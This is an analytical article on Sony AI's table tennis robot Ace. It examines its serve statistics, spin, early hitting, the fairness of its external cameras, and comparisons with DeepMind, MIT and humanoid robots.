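|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 177 | 20 (11%) | 48% |
| November 2025 | 102 | 9 (9%) | 56% |
| December 2025 | 171 | 14 (8%) | 56% |
| February 2026 | 125 | 2 (1.6%) | 55% |
| March 2026 | 109 | 23 (21%) | 61% |
| April 2026 | 40 | 8 (20%) | 65% |

The fall in February is unlikely to be chance. At December's rate, Ace would have scored about ten direct points, and it would score two or fewer in only roughly one session in 500. The fall is odd because Ace's serves had just become faster. The engineers had raised the limits on joint acceleration, and from February Ace's serves had more spin than the professionals' serves.

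Harder serves alone did not bring more direct points. For the March matches, the team prioritized serves with sidespin and topspin and removed serves that had tended to lose the rally. The share of direct points rose to 21%. This suggests that the choice of serves matters at least as much as the arm's strength, but the opponents had also changed, from Shiomi and two elite men in February to three professionals in March who had never seen Ace's serves.

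Direct points are also a poor guide to who wins. Ace won about the same share of its service points in February as in December because it did slightly better when the opponent returned the serve. In March, its record on serve improved because of direct points. It still won about half of the points in which the opponent returned the serve, as in earlier sessions.

Torrente and colleagues cite earlier match analyses in which professional men and women won about 53% of the points they served. They compare this with 51.5% to 58.7% for Ace in April 2026. But that range covers all six sessions together, including those against elite players, so it doesn't measure how Ace serves against professionals.

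The counts also don't match the published scores. Hirano's two matches had 63 points, so Ace can have served at most 32, but the table lists 40 serves for that session. The matches against the three opponents on 25 March had 318 points, so Ace would have served about 159, but the table lists 109. The session totals may include practice points or replayed serves, and may leave out some games.

Ace won 70% of all the points in its two matches against Hirano and about 65% of the points on its own serve, so it must have done at least as well when she served. Serving well was therefore not the reason it beat her.

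### Varied spin and early hitting

According to *Nature*'s press summary, Ace won points by using different types of spin rather than simply by hitting faster shots. The speeds from April 2025 are consistent with this, since Ace's fastest shot was slower than the fastest one it returned.

Ace's lack of a speed advantage is partly a design decision, so it doesn't show that speed would have been less useful than spin. Michael Spranger, the president of Sony AI, told the Associated Press, in an interview that Fortune carried, that the robot should not win just by hitting the ball faster than any human could.

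The variety comes from the software as well as the arm. Before each shot, a separate part of the program picks a skill, and the control policy carries it out. The 2026 version had a single network with nine skills, which combined three aims (left, middle or right) with three spin options (topspin, backspin or left to the policy). The 2025 version used a bank of different networks. For serves, the program picks the least-used serve from a group whose spin differs from that of the previous serve, so an opponent who has just worked out one serve is unlikely to face it again straight away.

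Hirano's account points to two other advantages. The first is consistency, as she found Ace difficult because it handled her spin and her hard shots equally well. The second is that she couldn't play on its emotions. Against a person, she attacks more when she is ahead, to discourage the opponent further, and she expects opponents who are desperate to win to get flustered. Ace plays the same way whatever the score, which isn't due to its cameras or motors.

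Ace also tends to hit the ball sooner after the bounce than people do, even when moving back would be better. Peter Dürr told Sony AI that this "just emerged" during training and that the team doesn't particularly like it, because it may limit the variety of Ace's shots. The team expects the timing to become more human as Ace explores more options in training.

Hitting the ball early gives the opponent much less time to prepare. Suppose the ball moves at 9 m/s after the bounce and Ace hits it 0.15 s sooner than a person would. The ball is then 1.35 m closer to the net, so a return at 12 m/s also takes 0.11 s less to travel back. In total, the opponent loses about a quarter of a second out of an average of 0.66 s between the other player's hit and their own. This is probably one of the main ways Ace's short delay helps it win points. A person who tried to hit every ball so early would make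 more mistakes.

Hitting early, however, gives Ace fewer measurements of the ball after the bounce and less time for a long swing, which may be another reason why its shots in April 2025 were fairly slow. The reward that Sony AI added for the 2026 version increases with the time between bounce and hit, so it should encourage Ace to wait a little longer. But in April 2026, Dürr still described early hitting as one of Ace's habits.

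Kinjiro Nakamura, who played at the 1992 Olympics, said he hadn't thought one of Ace's shots was possible, and that a human might now be able to do it too. A shot like that shows what Ace can do at its best, but the steady rallying Hirano described probably explains more about why it wins.

### Too many changes at once

Between April 2025 and spring 2026, Sony AI changed almost everything that could have made Ace stronger. It doubled the size of the policy network and trained it on shots from stronger players. It also improved the physics models, made the base lighter, put larger motors in two joints, sped up ball detection, and used a new search method to produce the serves. No one can tell from the scores how much each change contributed.

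The software changed so much that it is risky to give the new motors most of the credit. Conti and colleagues say their model predicts landing points better than the standard model, by enough to make the difference between just returning the ball and being able to aim it. The 2025 robot already used something better than the standard model, so its gain was smaller, but a robot that can aim will win more points even with the same arm.

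Opponents also had different amounts of experience against Ace, which makes the results harder to interpret. Akito Saeki played it in both April and December 2025, Mizuki Akagawa had faced it before the April matches, and others were playing it for the first time. None of the eight professionals who played Ace in spring 2026 had faced it before then. Players usually have years of practice against people but none against a robot that hits early and has no free hand.

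The spring scores are weak evidence that players learn. If the table lists the matches in order of play, Ace won 62% of the points in the first match of each session and 57% in later ones. Ryuzaki lost his first match 11–3, 11–2 and then won the next two. But the difference could be chance, and Shiomi did worse in March than in February, though Ace may have changed in those three weeks. Maeda mentions that a player's results can also vary from day to day because of warm-up, fatigue and confidence.

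Sony AI argues that fast sensing, learned control and predictable hardware are together sufficient for expert play. It doesn't claim that any one of them explains the result. The matches support its argument, but the three could be sufficient together even if one of them added little.

None of the later papers on Ace reports matches with one component removed. In such an experiment, the same players could face two versions of Ace in random order, for example one with spin measurements and one without, each with a policy trained for the information it receives. If the change moved Ace's share of points from 55% to 50%, the team would need about 1,560 points with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is more than 90 games per version, while the entire published spring series had 53. A large effect would take far fewer games to detect, and removing the spin sensors might well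 have a large effect.

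## Cameras around the court, and how other robots compare

Ace watches the ball from all around the court with nine frame cameras and three gaze control systems, while its opponent has two eyes on one side of the table. John Billingsley, a retired professor of mechatronics who helped pioneer robot table tennis contests in 1983, told the Associated Press that this makes it hard for a person to stand a chance. He said in the report, which Fortune carried, that he did not want to belittle the achievement, but he thought Sony had gone at the task "mob-handed", meaning in a large gang, and had used "sledgehammer techniques". *AI breakthrough* (Müller, 2026) reports that some users also call the comparison with humans unfair because Ace sees from several sides and isn't humanoid.

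The objection mixes up whether the matches were fair with whether a robot that has to carry its own sensors could do what Ace does. Even if the matches were fair, they are weak evidence of what a household robot could do, because it can't surround itself with cameras.

### Were the matches fair?

Michael Spranger, Sony AI's president, discussed fairness in the same report, though not in direct reply to Billingsley. He said it would be easy to build a superhuman table tennis robot, because a machine could suck in the ball and shoot it out faster than anyone could return it. Sony AI wanted Ace to have speed, reach and performance comparable to those of an athlete who trains at least 20 hours a week. Ace would then have to win through decisions, tactics and "to some extent, skill".

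This defence works better for the arm than for the sensors. Ace's racket moves about as fast as an elite player's, but Ace responds in 20.2 ms and measures spin from the ball's logo, both of which are far beyond human ability. Ace also doesn't seem to win mainly through tactics. Peter Stone told Sony AI that the *Nature* work concentrated on skill, meaning how to move the joints and produce spin or power, and that tactics and strategy could still improve.

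The camera positions do give Ace an advantage. In the earlier example, with two cameras 3 m apart, a pixel error put the ball's distance off by 2.6 mm. If the cameras were 6.5 cm apart, like a person's eyes, the same pixel error would put it off by 12 cm.

But the delay and the spin measurement probably matter more for fairness than where the cameras are. If Sony AI moved all twelve sensors to Ace's end of the table, Ace would locate the ball less accurately, but it would still respond in about 20 ms and could still measure the spin whenever the ball's logo faced the sensors.

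People also have advantages over Ace, since they can read the opponent's swing and retreat much further from the table. Walia (2026), in *Table tennis robot defeats some of world’s best players*, writes that professionals exploited Ace's limited reach and speed and its trouble with extreme or deceptive shots.

The matches seem to be a fair test of whether a complete machine can beat professionals at table tennis, since the sensors are part of the machine, but they didn't test who plays better with the same information. Sony AI could test that by delaying every measurement by 210 ms, so that Ace responded as late as a person. Ace would then have to learn to read the opponent's stroke, as people do, to return fast balls.

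### Other robots with cameras around the table

Many other table tennis robots also rely on outside cameras. *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's robot, the best-known attempt at full matches before Ace. Nguyen, Cancio and Kim built a light, fast arm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described in *High Speed Robotic Table Tennis Swinging Using Lightweight Hardware* (2025). In August 2026, twelve teams of humanoids competed at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, which Global Times covered in *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026).

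| Robot | Sensing | Body | Speed | Level of play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ace | 9 frame cameras at 200 Hz, 3 spin units | Custom eight-joint arm | Shots up to 16.4 m/s in April 2025 | Beat most of the professionals it played in 2026 |
| DeepMind | 2 ball cameras at 125 Hz, 20 motion-capture cameras for the opponent's racket | Industrial six-joint arm on two slides | Shots averaging 5.1 to 6.8 m/s, depending on the skill | Won 13 of 29 matches, none against advanced players |
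| MIT | 6 motion-capture cameras at 120 Hz | Fixed five-joint arm of 3 kg | Shots averaging 11 m/s, later 19 m/s | Hit launched balls, no matches |
| Humanoids at the Games | 10 motion-capture cameras | Same full-size humanoid for every team | About 0.3 s to see, decide and swing | Played one another |

DeepMind's robot had 22 cameras, compared with Ace's 12 sensors. Its arm and slides together had eight degrees of freedom, the same as Ace. Yet it won only 55% of its matches against players a professional coach had rated intermediate, though it beat every beginner. It couldn't serve, so the human always served, and neither side could win or lose a point on the serve.

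The main weakness of the robot described by D'Ambrosio and colleagues was backspin. They report that it returned about half of the balls with a little backspin and almost none with more. It returned 60% of balls with topspin of around 80 rad/s. Ace returned over 75% of shots with up to 450 rad/s of spin, and did so against stronger players.

DeepMind's robot judged spin on serves somewhat as a person does. Just before the hit, a small neural network used six successive measurements of the ball and the opponent's racket to classify the serve as topspin or backspin, but it did not measure the amount of spin. To get these measurements, the robot needed the 20 extra cameras, and opponents had to use a special racket fitted with lights.

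Peter Dürr told Sony AI that earlier projects, including DeepMind's, often combined high-quality cameras with off-the-shelf robots but didn't deeply optimise perception or the robot itself. That fits the 71 ms that DeepMind's arm took to carry out a command. But the two projects also trained their robots differently. Each of DeepMind's 17 skills had its own network with about 10,000 weights, compared with 4.5 million in Ace's 2026 policy, and the training shots came mostly from amateurs. DeepMind's researchers tried to train a specialist for fast balls and failed, and they blame a lack of data and the limits of the hardware.

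MIT's arm was built for fast hitting. Its motors sit near the shoulder, and it can accelerate the racket at 180 to 300 m/s², compared with 106 m/s² in the earlier example of Ace's run-up. It starts a revised swing 7.5 to 16 ms after receiving a new ball position. In the main test, it hit about 88% of the balls launched at it. According to heise online's *MIT builds high-precision and powerful table tennis robot*, the researchers later raised the average speed to 19 m/s, which is faster than Ace's best shot in April 2025.

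The MIT arm still could not play a match. It could reach only a crescent-shaped area around the centre line of the table, and its program did not aim at a landing point. The program assumed that the incoming ball had no spin, and the system needed balls wrapped in reflective tape, which changes how they fly. Nguyen and colleagues list spin estimation, ordinary balls and a larger workspace among the improvements still to be made.

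At the Games, eight of the ten cameras hung overhead and two stood near the net. A team from Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence beat the University of Hong Kong 2–0 in the final, according to *Humanoid robots take on table tennis challenge at WHRG* (Zhang, 2026). The Hong Kong team had designed its system to rely on onboard cameras, but for the competition it also connected the robot to motion capture, which Zhang says gives more precise information about the ball's position and spin.

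It is hard to say how well these humanoids play by human standards. One of them, AgiBot's Expedition A3, rallied with the Olympic champion Ding Ning at the opening ceremony, but that was an exhibition. In November 2026, two robots at a trade fair in Shanghai rallied for 142 shots, according to Xinhua's *AI vs. AI* (2026). Novinky's *Humanoidní roboti si zahráli stolní tenis. Předvedli rekordní počet úderů* (2026) calls this a world record. The robots would have to return about 99.5% of balls to have an even chance of a rally that long, so they were very consistent. But they were feeding each other balls they could return, which an opponent in a match would try not to do.

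All these robots had cameras around the table, so an outside view alone can't be enough to reach Ace's level. DeepMind's robot also had eight joints, and MIT's arm could hit hard, so neither of those is enough on its own either. The comparison doesn't show which difference mattered, because Ace differs from DeepMind's robot in its arm, delay, spin sensors, networks and training data all at once. The Games come closer to a controlled experiment because every team used the same humanoid, but the teams differed mostly in their software.

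### One humanoid with two sets of eyes

The best evidence on where to put the cameras comes from *SMASH* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which the Hong Kong team tested a small humanoid, a Unitree G1, with motion capture and then with only its own cameras. In the second set-up, a pair of lenses on the robot's head located the ball 60 times a second. Another camera pointed down at seven printed markers on the table, which the program used to work out the robot's position. The programs that predicted the ball's path and planned the stroke were the same in both tests, apart from some settings.

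| | Motion capture | Own cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Balls hit | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Balls returned | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Racket position error | 6.2 cm | 6.5 cm |
| Racket angle error | 5.0° | 6.4° |
| Racket speed error | 1.2 m/s | 1.6 m/s |

With its own cameras, the robot still got its racket to the ball but returned a third fewer balls. Each test had only 20 balls, so a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in 15. But a longer test supports the lower figure. Over 50 minutes, the robot touched 94% of 642 launched balls and returned 60%.

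The test changed more than the viewpoint. Motion capture also measured the ball twice as often and relied on a reflective coating that made the ball easy to find, so the slower camera or the uncoated ball may explain some of the lost returns.

Other results show problems specific to sensors on a moving body. The robot's own arm often blocked its view during backhands, and it returned only 39% of those balls, compared with 67% on the forehand. Smashes and low, crouching shots were hard to perform reliably without motion capture because the ball left the cameras' field of view. The robot also has to keep track of its own position. If it misjudges the direction of its head by half a degree, it misplaces a ball 3 m away by 2.6 cm. When Ren and colleagues made the head camera find both the ball and the markers, returns fell from 13 of 20 to 8 of 20. Ace avoids this problem because its position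 cameras stay still.

The humanoid used motion capture, but its racket errors were still six to eight times those Conti and colleagues estimate for Ace. The two sets of errors are defined slightly differently, but the gap is large. Even with Ace's cameras, this humanoid's body would be much less accurate than Ace's. The humanoid in *HITTER* also used motion capture and returned 24 of 26 balls, but opponents had to avoid playing short balls because it always hit at the end of the table.

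### Predicting the ball from a player's glasses

Alberico and colleagues tried an even more restricted view. They mounted one event camera on a pair of glasses that track where the wearer is looking, and recorded 30 sequences of play with five people. A motion-capture system supplied the ball's true path. Their program works as follows:

1. It keeps only the events in a window of 80 × 80 pixels around the point where the player is looking.
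2. It uses the glasses' motion sensors to cancel out the turning of the head, so that still objects drop out and moving ones remain.
3. It groups the remaining events and takes the roundest group of a plausible size as the ball.
4. It fits a circle to the ball and calculates the distance from its size:

$$Z = \frac{fR}{r}$$

Here $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $R$ is the ball's true radius of 2 cm, and $r$ is its radius in the picture.

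5. It fits smooth curves to several such positions and extends the path with the flight equation, using gravity and drag but no spin.

Searching only where the player looks cuts the average computing time from 16.2 ms to 1.5 ms and raises the share of successful detections from 81% to 93%. Those percentages match 22 and 25 successes out of 27, so the improvement in detection may come from only three cases.

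The researchers then compared the predicted bounce point with the real one. They ran the same flight equation on the positions from the glasses and on the true positions from motion capture.

| Time spent watching the ball | Error from the glasses | Error from true positions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 78 cm | 22 cm |
| 20 ms | 38 cm | 8 cm |
| 33 ms | 24 cm | 5 cm |
| Up to 200 ms | 15 cm | 1 cm |

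The right-hand column shows that the flight equation was good enough for these rallies, so most of the error comes from the measurements. A learned forecasting method reduced the 15 cm error to 11 cm. The frame cameras in Kreiser and colleagues' laboratory came within 1.8 cm in the best case.

Distance is probably the weakest measurement, because the program estimates it from the ball's size. In the earlier example, a one-pixel error in the ball's width caused a distance error of about 25 cm. With two cameras 30 cm apart, which a robot could carry on its shoulders, a one-pixel error would cause a distance error of less than 4 cm. This suggests that much of the error comes from using a single camera, and less from viewing the ball from the player's end.

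The researchers' ideal worst-case delay of 4.5 ms covers only detecting the ball. Each detection uses 5 ms of events and takes 1.5 ms to compute, so the oldest event is 6.5 ms old when the result arrives. An accurate forecast takes much longer. If a robot needs 200 ms of measurements to predict the bounce to within 15 cm, it has 50 ms left to swing at a ball that arrives in 250 ms.

The program also depends on the person wearing the glasses to find the ball, and it can lose track if they look away. A robot would have to aim its own view, as Ace does with its mirrors. Nobody connected the glasses to a robot to test this.

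None of these on-body systems measures spin. Alberico and colleagues expect measuring it from the player's position to be difficult even with an event camera, and Ren and colleagues call spin an open challenge. Ace's gaze control system may help. Hu and colleagues guided such a system with two ordinary cameras only 30 cm apart, so a robot could perhaps carry the whole set-up. The robot would then have to keep the telephoto lens pointed at the ball while it moved, and the ball's logo would be out of sight more often from one viewpoint than from three.

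### Where the result carries over

Walia argues that Ace's ability to predict and adapt could help robots in factories, homes, hospitals and on construction sites. Billingsley's objection applies to some of these places more than others. A factory can put fixed cameras around a machine and bolt the arm to the floor, as Sony AI did, so Ace's methods could transfer fairly directly. A robot that moves from room to room would need sensors on its own body, which Ace's matches did not test.

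Most of these jobs are also slower than table tennis. Ping Luo, who leads the Hong Kong team, told Zhang that one can think of the table "simply as a work surface", on which a robot might sort or clean. In 20 ms, an object moving at 1 m/s travels 2 cm, while a fast ball travels 40 cm. With slower objects, a robot could use slower cameras and take more measurements before it moves, so it may not need an outside view for much of this work.

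Walia also suggests quick reactions could let robots work safely beside people. Ace is weaker evidence for this. Reacting quickly to an orange ball doesn't show that a robot would notice a hand in its path, and in matches the net and table keep the player away from the arm. Sony AI also says early opponents wore helmets, pads and glasses, and that the team removed some of this gear only as it validated the robot and obtained safety certification.
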